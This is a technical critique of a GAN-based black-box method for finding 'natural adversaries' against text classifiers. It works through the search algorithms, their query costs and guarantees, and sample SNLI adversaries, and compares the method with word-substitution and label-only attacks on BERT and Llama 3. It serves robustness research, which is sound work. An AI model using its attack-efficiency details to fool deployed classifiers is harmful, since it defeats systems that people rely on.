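The decoder outputs discrete words, so whole regions of noise space decode to the same sentence. The classifier labels each sentence, and the natural adversary is the differently labelled sentence whose region comes closest to the inverted point. It may not be the sentence a reader would consider most similar to the original, since an unrelated sentence is chosen over a close paraphrase if its region is nearer.

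In the paper's synthetic example, the data lie along a curve and the classifier's boundary is a horizontal line. The inverter maps the points on the curve to a compact Gaussian cloud, and the generator maps the cloud back onto the curve.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the curve is the lower half of a circle of radius 1, the classifier's line is horizontal and runs through the circle's centre, and $x$ sits 30 degrees to the left of the lowest point. The line is 0.87 directly above $x$, and a search in the plane would stop just past it, inside the circle, where no data occur. The paper's caption describes this point straight above the input as "the nearest but impossible". The natural adversary is the point where the curve reaches the line, 60 degrees further left, at a distance of 1.05 along the curve.

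The paper's stated aim is to find the nearest instance along the data manifold, which is the curve in this example. The formula instead measures distance in noise space, which can give a different answer because the generator stretches some parts of that space and compresses others. Suppose the curve has length 1, with data spread evenly along it, and the generator maps a one-dimensional Gaussian onto it in order. Suppose also that $x$ is at position 0.933, and the prediction changes at 0.85 on one side and 0.99 on the other. The change at 0.99 is nearer along the curve (0.057 against 0.083). But the three positions correspond to noise values of 1.50, 1.04 and 2.33, so the change at 0.85 is nearer in noise space (0.46 against 0.83). A learned generator from 100 dimensions to 300 can distort distances in much more complicated ways, so "nearest" in the definition means nearest in the noise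 space of this particular generator.

### A perfect classifier also has natural adversaries

The definition mentions neither the correct label nor the meaning of the sentence, so the existence of a natural adversary is not evidence that the classifier made a mistake. If the generator can produce sentences with different correct labels, even a classifier that is always right has a natural adversary for every input, namely the nearest sentence with a different correct label. A classifier that answers "neutral" to everything has no natural adversaries.

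The distance can be evidence only when compared with $d$, the distance from the inverted point to the nearest sentence whose correct label differs from that of $x$. The method doesn't measure $d$. The comparison assumes that the classifier was right about $x$ and that the inverted point decodes to $x$.

- If $\Delta z < d$, the adversary still has the original correct label, so the new prediction is wrong.
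- If $\Delta z = d$, the classifier may simply have noticed that the right answer changed.
- If $\Delta z > d$, the classifier has missed a real change of label somewhere closer than the adversary. It has made a mistake, but on a sentence that the method doesn't return.

A flip is therefore a proven error only if it happens closer than $d$, and finding $d$ would require people to label the sentences around each input. Zhao, Dua and Singh wanted a method that runs on unlabelled data, so they chose a definition that avoids this work. As a result, a short $\Delta z$ could mean either that the classifier is fragile or that the input is close to a sentence with a different correct answer.

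The generator can't help determine whether changing a sentence changes the right answer, because it is trained on single sentences without the premise or the label. "A boy is playing outside" and "A boy is playing inside" are both plausible sentences, but whether replacing one with the other changes the answer depends on the premise.

### When the search starts from the wrong sentence

The inverted point may not decode to the original sentence, although everything above assumed that it does. Even without an inverter, the autoencoder sometimes fails to reproduce a sentence from its own code. Inversion adds another error, because a real sentence's code may lie off the generator's surface, in which case even the best possible inverter can only find the nearest code on that surface.

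If the decoded sentence differs from the original, its prediction may differ too. When the prediction does differ, the inverted point itself satisfies the constraint in the definition, so the minimum distance is zero.

The pseudocode for the two searches doesn't catch this. Both record the prediction for the original sentence, $f(x)$, compute $z'$, and then query the classifier only at points some distance from $z'$.

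In an invented example, the premise is "A boy in a blue shirt kicks a ball across a field" and the hypothesis is "A boy is playing outside". The classifier correctly predicts entailment. Suppose the inverter is slightly off, and the code it leads to decodes to "A boy is playing inside".

| Point | Sentence | Classifier's answer | Queried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A boy is playing outside | Entailment (correct) | Yes |
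| $z'$ | A boy is playing inside | Contradiction (correct) | No |
| $z'$ plus a step of 0.006 | A boy is playing inside | Contradiction (correct) | Yes |

In the text experiments, the outward search starts with points less than 0.01 from $z'$. In the example, these points all decode to the sentence about playing inside, so the search stops at once and reports an adversary at almost zero distance. The inverter changed the sentence and the classifier answered correctly both times, but the small distance makes the classifier look extremely fragile.

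Such errors can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. The starting point depends only on the sentence, so every classifier gets the same wrong one. A weaker classifier that doesn't distinguish *outside* from *inside* would keep predicting entailment when the correct label is contradiction, so the search would have to go further before the prediction changed. This would give the weaker classifier a larger $\Delta z$ and make it look more robust.

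How often this happened is unknown, because the paper reports neither how many inverted points decode to their original sentence nor how many already have a different prediction. The inverter has little room for error. The average $\Delta z$ for the three entailment classifiers lay between 0.12 and 0.26, while typical noise vectors have length 10. An inverter that misses the right vector by 0.03 in each of the 100 coordinates starts the search 0.3 away from it, which is further than the average adversary. An error of that size is harmless if the decoded sentence stays the same, but distances this small are hard to interpret without knowing whether it does.

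One could detect the problem by decoding $z'$ and comparing the words with the original, which takes no queries, or by checking the prediction, which takes one. Each round of the text search, by comparison, uses 100. One could then discard the sentences that fail. Another option is to compare later predictions with the prediction at $z'$ instead of $f(x)$. This removes the spurious zero distances, but it produces an adversary for the reconstructed sentence and not for the one the user supplied.

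OpenAttack, a later toolkit of text attacks by other developers, includes a version of the method for SNLI that encodes the sentence, inverts the code and samples around the result, also without querying the inverted point. Its default setting, which is for a different dataset, SST (film-review sentences labelled by sentiment), has a bigger gap because it uses neither the inverter nor a search. It adds noise to the sentence's code, decodes it once, and returns the output as an adversary if the prediction has changed. A comment in that part of the source code reads "Something maybe wrong here". A success rate measured with this default is how often a noisy autoencoder damages a sentence badly enough to change its predicted label.

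### Improving the inverted point

Zhao, Dua and Singh knew that the search needs an accurate inverter to look in the right neighbourhood. They reported that fine-tuning the inverted vector with the GAN fixed could further refine the adversaries, but they gave no measurements and left further work on it for later.

They don't spell out the procedure. The obvious version starts at $z = I(c)$ and repeatedly takes a small step that brings the generated code closer to the real one:

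$$z \leftarrow z - \eta \, \nabla_z \lVert G(z) - c \rVert,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This only needs the generator's gradient, so the classifier can remain a black box. It also corrects errors one sentence at a time, whereas the inverter has to learn a single rule for all sentences.

Fine-tuning is at best a partial remedy because it can't reach a code that the generator can't produce. It also compares codes rather than words, so the decoder may produce different words even when the codes are closer. And unless the procedure keeps something like the noise term, the vector can drift to a part of noise space where the generator wasn't trained, which would improve the starting point but worsen the points around it.

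*AdvExpander* (2020), which attacks classifiers by inserting modifiers into a text, suggests that training the inverter only on the original dataset may not be enough to learn a smooth latent space. The inverter seems not to be the cause, because it sets where the search starts, while the generator and decoder determine whether neighbouring noise vectors give similar sentences. The objection does apply to the model as a whole, since all of its networks were trained on the same short SNLI sentences. *AdvExpander* instead pre-trains its generative model on a large corpus and generates only the modifiers, so it does not have to reconstruct the rest of the sentence.

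Zhao, Dua and Singh also found that they had to balance the capacities of the generator, the critic and the inverter carefully to avoid problems such as "model collapse". This is a familiar problem for the generator and critic, and it directly affects inversion. If the generator covers only some kinds of sentence, there is no good noise vector for the inverter to find for the other kinds. It is less clear how the inverter could contribute, since it trains after the other networks and can't make them collapse. Perhaps they also meant an inverter that maps many different codes to nearly the same noise vector, so that searches for quite different sentences would begin at almost the same place.

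## The two searches, their query cost and what they guarantee

Zhao, Dua and Singh use random sampling to find the point nearest the inverted point $z'$ that changes the prediction, because a black-box classifier provides no gradient to follow. The October 2017 version of their paper had one search, which they said required a lot of computation. The final version, from February 2018, added a faster one. Both searches use only the classifier's predicted label, not its probability.

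### Iterative stochastic search

The original procedure samples $N$ noise vectors in a shell of thickness $\Delta r$ around $z'$ and moves outward, one shell at a time, until a prediction changes. Zhao, Dua and Singh set $N = 100$ and $\Delta r = 0.01$ for text. For images, they set $N = 5{,}000$ and used the same thickness.

1. Query the classifier with the original sentence and record its prediction $y$. Compute $z'$ and set the radius $r$ to 0.
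2. Draw $N$ random vectors $\epsilon$ with lengths between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$.
3. Decode each point $z' + \epsilon$ to a sentence, query the classifier with it, and store the sentence if the prediction differs from $y$.
4. If there is nothing in the store, increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the stored sentence whose noise vector is nearest to $z'$.

The search completes a shell even if the very first sample changes the prediction, so that it can pick the nearest of several flips. This makes little difference to the result, because two points in the same shell differ in distance by less than 0.01. An adversary at distance $\Delta z$ costs

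$$1 + N \left\lceil \frac{\Delta z}{\Delta r} \right\rceil$$

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. The cost is proportional to the distance, so a robust classifier takes longer to test than a fragile one.

The search carries only the radius from one shell to the next, so it can't favour directions that looked promising. Later methods use gradients or reinforcement learning for this. Close to $z'$, many of the 100 samples may also decode to the original sentence. A program could store the label of every sentence it has tried and skip the repeats, but the pseudocode queries the classifier for every sample, so a search may test far fewer different sentences than it makes queries.

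### Hybrid shrinking search

The faster procedure starts with a wide range and narrows it. It needs two more settings, an upper limit on the search distance and the number $B$ of successive failures after which it stops. It has a wide phase and a thin phase.

In the wide phase, the search keeps a lower limit $l$, which starts at 0, and an upper limit $r$. Each round draws $N$ vectors with lengths between $l$ and $r$ and queries the classifier with the decoded sentences.

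- If any prediction changes, the search stores the nearest such sentence, lowers $r$ to its distance and sets $l$ back to 0.
- If no prediction changes, it raises $l$ to the midpoint of $l$ and $r$.

The phase ends once $r - l$ is smaller than $\Delta r$. The thin phase then works inward from $r$ in shells of thickness $\Delta r$, again with $N$ samples each. If a sample flips the prediction, the search replaces the stored sentence with the new one, lowers $r$ to that sample's distance and resets the count of misses. If no sample in the shell does, it lowers $r$ by $\Delta r$ and adds one to the count. The search stops after $B$ misses in a row, or when $r$ reaches 0, and returns the last sentence it stored.

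The search raises the lower limit after a miss on the assumption that flips are more common further out. The next round puts all its samples into the outer half of the range, which doubles their density there. Setting the limit back to 0 after a flip lets the search sample the inner region again.

The pseudocode doesn't specify how to spread the lengths over a wide range, which matters a lot in 100 dimensions because volume grows with the 100th power of the radius. If the samples were uniform by volume in a ball of radius 0.64, about 99.8% of them would lie between 0.60 and 0.64. Even if 100 samples all flipped the prediction, the nearest would typically lie only about 5% inside the limit, so the range would shrink very slowly. To narrow the range quickly, the search has to choose a random direction and, separately, a length drawn uniformly from the range. The example below assumes that it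 does.

### A worked example

Suppose $N = 100$, $\Delta r = 0.01$, the upper limit is 0.64 and $B = 5$. The first round finds a few sentences that change the prediction, the nearest at a distance of 0.30. The second round finds none, the third finds one at 0.22, and later rounds find no more.

| Round | Range of distances | Nearest flip | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 |
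| 2 | 0 to 0.30 | None | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.22 | 0 to 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.22 | None | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.11 to 0.22 | None | 0.165 to 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.165 to 0.22 | None | 0.193 to 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.193 to 0.22 | None | 0.206 to 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.206 to 0.22 | None | Narrower than 0.01, so the thin phase begins |
| 9–13 | Five shells, from 0.21–0.22 in to 0.17–0.18 | None | Stop |

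The 8 wide rounds and 5 shells take 1,300 queries, not counting the one for the original sentence. If the iterative search also found nothing nearer, it would reach 0.22 in its 22nd shell, after 2,200 queries. The hybrid search is 1.7 times as fast in this example. It finds the sentence it will return in its first 300 queries and uses the other 1,000 to look for a nearer one.

### Estimated costs

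Zhao, Dua and Singh don't report how many queries their searches used, but one can estimate the number for the iterative search from the average distances they report. For the three entailment classifiers, the averages were between 0.12 and 0.26, which means 12 to 26 shells, or roughly 1,200 to 2,600 queries per sentence. For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the averages were 1.24 against a random forest and 1.61 against LeNet, a small convolutional network. At 5,000 samples per shell, that comes to about 620,000 to 805,000 queries per digit.

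Using averages is reasonable because the cost is proportional to the distance, and rounding up to whole shells adds at most one shell to the average. The estimate should still be about right if the reported distances came from the hybrid search, since Zhao, Dua and Singh found that the two searches give similar adversaries.

The estimate is more sensitive to how the search draws its samples. The final pseudocode places the length of each noise vector between $r$ and $r + \Delta r$. The 2017 pseudocode placed each element of the vector in that range, and it started one step above zero, with elements between 0.01 and 0.02. In 100 dimensions, such a vector has a length between 0.1 and 0.2, so a search that followed the older wording would cover the average text distances in one or two rounds, or 100 to 200 queries. The older wording may have been a mistake that the final version corrected, but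 if it matches what the program did, the estimates above are much too high.

If the final wording is taken literally, comparing three classifiers on the paper's 1,260 test sentences would take around 6.5 million queries. That is practical for small classifiers run on one's own machine, but harder for a remote service, whose owner may charge for queries or limit them. Zhao, Dua and Singh searched for adversaries against Google Translate through its API, using a test on the German translation in place of a predicted label. They give no distances for those searches, so a similar estimate isn't possible.

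They report that the hybrid search is about four times faster than the iterative one, but they don't give the upper limit or the value of $B$ used, or say whether "faster" refers to queries or running time. If both searches use the same $N$, a fourfold reduction in queries is hard to achieve on text. With $B = 5$, a hybrid search that finds a flip at 0.26 then needs five misses to finish the wide phase. Including the round that found the flip and five shells, it takes at least 11 rounds, while the iterative search takes 26, so the hybrid search reduces queries by a factor of at most 2.4. Even with $B = 1$, the factor would be only 3.7. For an adversary at 0.12, it would be 1.2 with $B = 5$.

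Digits leave much more room for extra rounds. For an adversary at distance 1.61, the hybrid search could finish in 14 rounds with $B = 5$, compared with 161 for the iterative search, so it could run many more rounds and still be four times as fast. The reported fourfold speedup therefore probably describes images, or a hybrid search with fewer samples per round. The 2017 version suggested using fewer samples for the coarse part of a search, although the final pseudocode uses the same $N$ throughout.

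### Can the search fail?

Zhao, Dua and Singh state that their search is guaranteed to find an adversary, and that the distance to this adversary is an upper bound on the distance to the optimal one. The upper bound is correct, because if a sentence decoded at distance 0.22 changes the prediction, the nearest such sentence can't be further away than 0.22. However, the search is not guaranteed to find an adversary.

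The iterative search stops only when it succeeds. If a classifier outputs "neutral" for every input, the search runs forever. It can also run forever against an ordinary classifier, because it never returns to a shell it has passed. For example, if the only points that change the prediction lie in a few directions at distances between 0.10 and 0.15, and the samples miss them, the search moves on and never ends.

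The guarantee would hold if, beyond some distance, at least a fixed, nonzero share of every shell changed the prediction. However small that share is, the chance of missing it in shell after shell shrinks to zero, so the search eventually stops. This assumption may well hold for most real classifiers, since points far enough out decode to very different sentences. But the distance could be large. Reaching a distance of 10 from $z'$, about the length of a typical noise vector, takes 1,000 shells and 100,000 queries. Most points there have a length of about 14, outside the range used to train the generator, so a flip at such a distance is weak evidence about natural sentences.

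The hybrid search stops in practice, but it may have nothing to return. Suppose that predictions change only at distances beyond 0.7 and the upper limit is 0.64. The search finds no adversary in seven wide rounds, then none in five thin shells just inside 0.64. After 1,200 queries the pseudocode reaches its last line, which returns a sentence that the search never stored. The paper doesn't include a remedy, though a simple one would be to double the upper limit and start again.

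OpenAttack's reimplementation for SNLI takes ten samples per round, doubles the range after a round with no adversary, and returns nothing after six failed rounds, so a failed search uses only 60 queries. However, it can't replace measuring distances with few queries, because it starts too far out. In the first round it draws each coordinate of the noise uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, which in a 100-dimensional noise space gives vectors of length about 0.29. This is longer than the average distance to an adversary in any of the three text experiments, so the search skips the region where Zhao, Dua and Singh found most of their adversaries. Later rounds sample at lengths of about 0.58, 1.2, 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2.

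### How much a miss rules out

A single sample that changes the prediction proves an upper bound on the minimum distance, but no number of misses can prove a lower bound. If a share $p$ of a shell changes the prediction, 100 independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 3%. So after 100 misses one can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of the shell changes the prediction. After 5,000 misses, the figure is 0.06%.

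Each of these limits applies to a single shell. An iterative search that stops at 0.22 has passed through 21 shells without a flip, and the limit that holds for all 21 together with 95% confidence is about 6%. The share is also measured over points rather than sentences, so a sentence that occupies a thousandth of a shell has very little effect on it, even if that sentence is a close paraphrase of the original and exactly the adversary one wants to find.

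The search can overshoot by a lot when only a small share of points flips the prediction. Suppose that, from some distance outward, one point in a thousand does. Then 100 samples from a shell have a 9.5% chance of including a flip, and the search needs 10 or 11 shells on average to find one. It stops about 0.1 too far out, which is a large error when the average adversary lies between 0.12 and 0.26.

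Few samples near the minimum distance should flip the prediction, because in 100 dimensions a random step usually has only about a tenth of its length in any particular direction. As an idealised case, suppose the prediction changes across a flat boundary whose nearest point is 0.05 from $z'$. A step of length 0.06 crosses the boundary only if at least five sixths of its length is directly towards it, which practically never happens by chance. With 100 samples per shell, the search has only an even chance of finding a flip by a distance of about 0.19, nearly four times the true minimum. With 5,000 samples per shell, which takes fifty times as many queries, that distance falls only to about 0.14.

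Real boundaries in noise space are unlikely to be flat, since they follow the edges of the regions that decode to particular sentences. But the example suggests how to interpret the measured distances: a random search tends to stop where flips become common enough to hit, rather than at the nearest flip, which is the one that defines a natural adversary.

The definition and the search can rank classifiers differently. For example, classifier A might change its prediction at a distance of 0.05 in a few rare directions but otherwise not until 0.30, while classifier B never changes its prediction before 0.15 but often does just beyond that. By the definition, A has the nearer adversary. But the search will almost always report about 0.30 for A and 0.15 for B, so A will look twice as robust.

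This measure may still be useful, because someone interested in ordinary variation in the input may care more about how common errors are than about a single rare one. However, the measured distance depends on $N$, so distances from searches with different sample sizes aren't comparable. It is also partly random. Running the search several times on the same sentence and keeping the smallest distance would tighten the upper bound, and the spread of the results would show roughly how much chance affects them.

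An adversary that is closer to the input than any sentence with a different correct answer is a proven error, even if the search missed a closer one. But overshooting makes proven errors rarer, because the search skips nearby errors and moves towards more distant sentences, which are more likely to have a different correct answer.

### Why narrowing can miss nearer flips

The hybrid search saves queries mainly by sampling the inner region more thinly. In the worked example, three wide rounds cover the distances below 0.11: the opening round, the round from 0 to 0.30 and the round from 0 to 0.22. They put about nine samples in total into each 0.01 shell of that region, where the iterative search would put 100. If none of the nine flips the model's output, that only rules out shells where more than about 28% of samples would flip it.

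Suppose 5% of the shell between 0.10 and 0.11 changes the prediction. A hundred samples would all miss that 5% less than 1% of the time, but nine would all miss it 63% of the time. After round 4 fails, the lower limit moves up to 0.11, and it would return to 0 only if the search found another flip. The thin phase stops at 0.17, so it doesn't sample this shell again either.

Raising $B$ helps, but each extra shell takes $N$ more queries. With $B = 22$ the thin phase would reach $z'$, but the search would take 3,000 queries, more than the iterative search it was meant to speed up. A smaller $B$ relies on flips near the best one found so far to lead the search inward step by step. That works if flips become gradually rarer towards $z'$, but not if a gap separates a group of flips close to $z'$ from the rest.

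Zhao, Dua and Singh say that the two searches reach similar adversaries, which is some evidence that such gaps were not a serious problem in their experiments. But both searches rely on random directions, so both tend to miss flips that occupy a tiny share of a shell, and agreement between the searches can't rule out such flips.

### Word-substitution attacks

Most other black-box attacks on text classifiers replace words, usually with synonyms. A text of $W$ words with $T$ possible replacements for each has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions, or about 60 million for ten words with five replacements each. Even so, these attacks often succeed within a few dozen queries.

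*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search algorithms while holding the allowed replacements fixed. One target was BERT, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on SNLI. The table shows the average number of queries per successful attack, with the success rate in brackets, for replacements from two lexical databases. WordNet records synonyms and other relations between words, and HowNet describes words by their basic units of meaning.

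| Search algorithm | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19 (49.6%) | 77 (87.3%) |
| Beam search, width 8 | 49 (52.6%) | 125 (89.4%) |
| Importance ranking by deletion | 30 (46.7%) | 47 (84.8%) |
| Genetic algorithm | 250 (52.2%) | 477 (89.0%) |
| Particle swarm | 975 (51.9%) | 398 (89.1%) |

The greedy search tries every allowed replacement for every word, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and repeats. Beam search does the same but keeps the eight best texts at each step. Importance ranking saves queries on long texts. It first deletes each word in turn to see how much the classifier depends on it, then replaces words in order of importance. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm each maintain a population of 60 altered texts and combine the more successful ones.

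The iterative search takes an estimated 1,200 to 2,600 queries, which is well above most of these figures and 60 to 140 times the 19 queries of the greedy search with WordNet. The comparison is rough because of several differences, some of which favour the iterative search while others count against it.

Yoo and colleagues averaged queries over successful attacks only. With WordNet, about half the attacks failed, and the average leaves out the queries used on them. An iterative search continues until it succeeds, so its average includes the difficult sentences. The allowed replacements also affect the average. When Yoo and colleagues took replacements from neighbouring word vectors, under strict similarity requirements, the greedy search needed only 7 queries on average but succeeded on just 19.8% of the sentences, because with so few candidates an attack either works almost at once or runs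 out of replacements.

The aims also differ. A word-substitution attack can stop at any flip that satisfies its constraints, while the iterative search starts next to $z'$ and uses most of its queries to check that there is no nearer flip. If any flip were enough, the search could start sampling at a distance of 0.3, as OpenAttack does, and avoid most of the queries.

Perhaps the most important difference is the feedback each method uses. All the algorithms in the table use the probability of the correct label. If replacing one word lowers it from 95% to 80%, the attacker knows that the replacement helps even though the prediction hasn't changed. The two searches in noise space use only the predicted label, so they treat a sample that leaves it unchanged as a failure. They could also use probabilities, for instance to concentrate samples in directions that make the original label less likely,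 but the method would then work only on classifiers that reveal probabilities.

The comparison can reverse for longer texts. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, Yoo and colleagues' greedy search needed between 810 and 3,668 queries per successful attack on BERT, and their particle swarm search needed between 20,279 and 62,346. The number of queries grows with the square of the number of words for greedy search, and linearly for importance ranking. For a search in noise space, it depends on distance and not directly on length. This advantage is only theoretical here, because longer texts would require a better autoencoder.

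Query counts for short texts have stayed low against newer models. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, attacked six models, from DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) to Llama 3, with WordNet synonyms. On film reviews averaging 20 words, tested on five of the models, an attack that ranks words by deletion took 48 to 60 queries on average. It took 153 to 171 on news items averaging 43 words, and 303 to 593 on film reviews averaging 215 words. They then deleted whole chunks of text to find the one that mattered most and examined single words only within it, which lowered the range for the short reviews to 36 to 49 queries. Like Yoo and colleagues, they used the model's probabilities and counted only successful attacks, and their data didn't include entailment.

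#### Attacks that see only labels

A fairer comparison is with attacks that, like the searches in noise space, see only the predicted label. *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation* (Ni, Gong and Liu, 2025) describes a sampling attack that can run with or without the target model's probabilities. It keeps a distribution over possible replacements for each word. Each iteration draws 100 altered texts, scores them, and shifts the distributions towards the replacements that occur in the better-scoring half. With a limit of 50 iterations, an attack can test up to 5,000 texts, about twice the upper estimate for the iterative search on a sentence.

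This attack succeeded much less often without probabilities. Against a BERT-type classifier of news topics, it succeeded 98.0% of the time with probabilities and 36.9% with labels alone. The rates were 96.5% and 47.4% for one-sentence film reviews, and 100% and 76.0% for long reviews. The lack of probabilities may not explain the whole gap, because the label-only attacks also changed fewer words on the news data (7.7% against 11.0%) and stayed closer to the original meaning. Still, the comparison suggests that a search of a few thousand label-only queries isn't unusually wasteful. Unlike Zhao, Dua and Singh's searches, Ni and colleagues' attack also uses the results of one round to choose the samples for the next.

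Another label-only method, *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), resembles the hybrid shrinking search more closely. It first replaces words with random synonyms until the prediction changes, which usually alters far more of the text than necessary. It then restores the original words one at a time, always choosing the word that brings the text closest to the original in meaning while keeping the prediction changed. When it can restore no more words, it looks for better synonyms for those still replaced. Both methods start from a distant flip and work towards the original, but each word *HQA-Attack* restores is a step towards the original text, whereas the hybrid search discards the direction of its best flip and samples all directions again. A similar approach in noise space could test points on the line between $z'$ and the best flip. If the prediction at $z'$ is the same as for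 the original sentence, repeated halving with seven queries would locate a change of prediction on a line of length 0.64 to within 0.005.

Liu and colleagues argue that label-only attacks are the realistic case, because most commercial services don't reveal confidence scores. They also point out that earlier label-only attacks wasted many queries on maintaining a large population of candidates or on inaccurate gradient estimates.

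Low query counts may also reflect easy benchmarks. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) found that simple heuristics based on neighbouring words, which choose replacements without using the target model, achieved substantial success rates with about a tenth of the queries. It concluded that the usual benchmark tasks are too easy and their constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods.

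The search in noise space has no such constraints. Yoo and colleagues required the replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word, and required an automatic similarity score of at least 0.9. Such filters are imperfect, but they run before a sentence is sent to the classifier, so they use no queries. One could add a similarity filter to either of Zhao, Dua and Singh's searches. Each round would then send fewer sentences to the classifier, but the search would probably have to draw more samples, or go further out, before it found a sentence that passed the filter and changed the classifier's prediction.

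## What the published example sentences show

Neither search checks whether the correct label has changed, so someone has to read the sentences it returns. Zhao, Dua and Singh published six adversaries for entailment classifiers, seven for Google Translate, and ten sentences that they sampled near two originals without attacking any model. These examples show what kinds of change the search makes, but there are too few to estimate how often each kind occurs, and the paper doesn't explain how they were chosen.

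When a classifier labels the original sentence correctly but predicts a different label for the altered one, the new prediction is an error if the correct label has stayed the same. If the correct label has changed too, the classifier may have correctly followed the change in meaning, or, with three possible labels, it may have switched to the wrong one.

### Six adversaries for entailment classifiers

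The attacks targeted three classifiers of increasing complexity. The embedding classifier averages word vectors, so it ignores word order. The LSTM classifier processes the words in order. The TreeLSTM classifier combines words according to the sentence's grammatical structure. It was one of the best classifiers available for the task.

In one pair, the premise describes a man grilling in blue jean shorts, and the original hypothesis, "The man is walking his dog", is a contradiction. In the other, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees" and the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods". That pair is neutral because a man among trees may or may not be lost.

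| Premise | Generated hypothesis | Classifier | Change of prediction | Correct label | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grilling | The man is walking by the dog | Embedding | Contradiction to entailment | Contradiction or neutral (disputable) | Wrong |
| Grilling | The person is walking a dog | LSTM | Contradiction to entailment | Contradiction | Wrong |
| Grilling | A man is winning a race | TreeLSTM | Contradiction to neutral | Contradiction (disputable) | Probably wrong |
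| Woods | The man is lost at the woods | Embedding | Contradiction to neutral, as printed | Neutral | Right, as printed |
| Woods | The man is crying in the woods | LSTM | Neutral to contradiction | Neutral | Wrong |
| Woods | The man is lost in a bed | TreeLSTM | Neutral to contradiction | Contradiction (disputable) | Probably right |

Five of the six are grammatical. "Lost at the woods" should have *in*, and "lost in a bed" is grammatical but strange.

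The correct labels in the table follow SNLI's rule that both sentences describe the same photo. Bowman and colleagues adopted this rule because labels are ambiguous without it. In their example, one sentence is about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other is about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two boats. Under the one-photo rule, a hypothesis is a contradiction if it is definitely false of the photo the premise describes.

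The clearest error is "The person is walking a dog". Replacing *man* with *person* and *his* with *a* only makes the hypothesis less specific, so it still contradicts the premise.

The correct label for "The man is walking by the dog" is less certain. Someone who is grilling might take a few steps past a dog, so an annotator could reasonably choose neutral. But entailment is still wrong, because the premise doesn't mention a dog. A flipped prediction can therefore prove an error even when the correct label may have changed, as long as the new prediction is wrong under every reasonable label.

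"A man is winning a race" shares only the words *man* and *is* with the original hypothesis. The label "neutral" is wrong under the one-photo rule, because a man at a grill can't also be winning a race, but it would be right without the rule, because "a man" could be somebody else. Even if the label is an error, the example doesn't show that a small change caused it, because the new sentence describes a completely different event. The TreeLSTM gets about 11% of ordinary SNLI test pairs wrong, so a search that tries hundreds of new sentences will probably find a mistake of this kind.

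"The man is crying in the woods" shows that a sentence can change in meaning and keep the same correct label. Crying is different from being lost, but a man walking among trees may or may not be crying, just as he may or may not be lost. The correct label is therefore still neutral, and "contradiction" is wrong.

"The man is lost in a bed", by contrast, arguably exposes no error. SNLI's instructions to crowd workers included a very similar example of a definitely false description, "The pets are sitting on a couch" for a photo of two dogs running through a field. An annotated set of entailment pairs hosted on Hugging Face also labels a family walking along a dirt path and a family playing board games at their dinner table as a contradiction, with the explanation that they can't be in both places. A man walking among large trees isn't in a bed either, so the TreeLSTM was probably right to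 switch to "contradiction". The case is disputable mainly because the sentence is so odd. An annotator who took *bed* to mean a flower bed might choose neutral.

The paper gives the true label of "The man is lost at the woods" as neutral, but reports that the embedding classifier's prediction changed from contradiction to neutral. If that is accurate, the classifier was wrong about the original sentence and right about the adversary. The sentence still meets the definition of a natural adversary, which only requires the prediction to change. Or the paper may have printed the two predictions in the wrong order, in which case the new prediction is an error.

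In both cases, the classifier assigned different labels to two sentences that mean the same thing, so one of the labels was wrong. The original must have been very close to the classifier's decision boundary, because replacing one word of seven moves the average word vector by only a seventh of the difference between the vectors for *in* and *at*.

#### Better classifiers and larger changes

Zhao, Dua and Singh observed that it took much more substantial changes to fool the more accurate classifiers. The examples fit this observation. The embedding classifier changed its answer when the man in the sentence walked by a dog instead of walking it, or when a single preposition changed, while the TreeLSTM did so only when the man was in a completely different situation.

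It is less clear that the TreeLSTM was fooled. A good entailment classifier should ignore a change from *man* to *person* but respond when the man moves from the woods to a bed. If the search can change the prediction only by moving the man to a bed, the classifier may be working properly.

Neither of the two published pairs starts from entailment, the label that an edit changes most easily. A hypothesis follows from its premise only if every part of it does, so changing one detail can break the entailment. A contradiction needs only one conflict, and almost any activity that can't be done at a grill conflicts with grilling. About a third of SNLI's pairs are entailments, so these two examples probably make the correct label look more stable than it was across the full experiment's 1,260 sentences.

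### What changes near a sentence

The ten sentences sampled without a target classifier show more directly what the neighbourhood of a sentence contains. Zhao, Dua and Singh describe them as grammatical and close in meaning to the originals. All ten are grammatical, but whether they are close depends on which parts of the meaning matter.

Five of the published examples come from "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach". All five are about dogs outdoors, and in four the dogs are still running. A grassy field replaces the beach in two sentences, and a path, a hill and a trail replace it in the others. Two sentences have only one dog.

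The other five come from "A man playing an electric guitar on stage". A man is playing in all five, but none mentions a stage. He plays an electric guitar in the first, an acoustic guitar in the second and an accordion in the third. In the fourth he is playing *with* an electronic device, and in the fifth *with* an elephant, which gives *play* a different sense.

All five objects follow the word *an*, which may help explain why *elephant* appeared near *electric guitar*. Once the decoder has written *an*, the next word has to begin with a vowel sound, and *elephant* fits as well as *electric*. All five sentences also add the verb *is*, turning a caption fragment into a full sentence. Full sentences are more common than fragments in SNLI, where Bowman and colleagues found that a parser analysed 74.0% of premises and 88.9% of hypotheses as full sentences.

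Treating each original as a premise and the sentences generated from it as hypotheses can show how much of the original meaning survives. Each original follows from itself, so the starting label is entailment. Of the ten new sentences, only "A man is playing an electric guitar" clearly follows. Two are arguable, because an electric guitar might count as an electronic device and a beach might have a hill. The other seven contradict their originals under the one-photo rule, so an accurate classifier would change its prediction for at least those seven.

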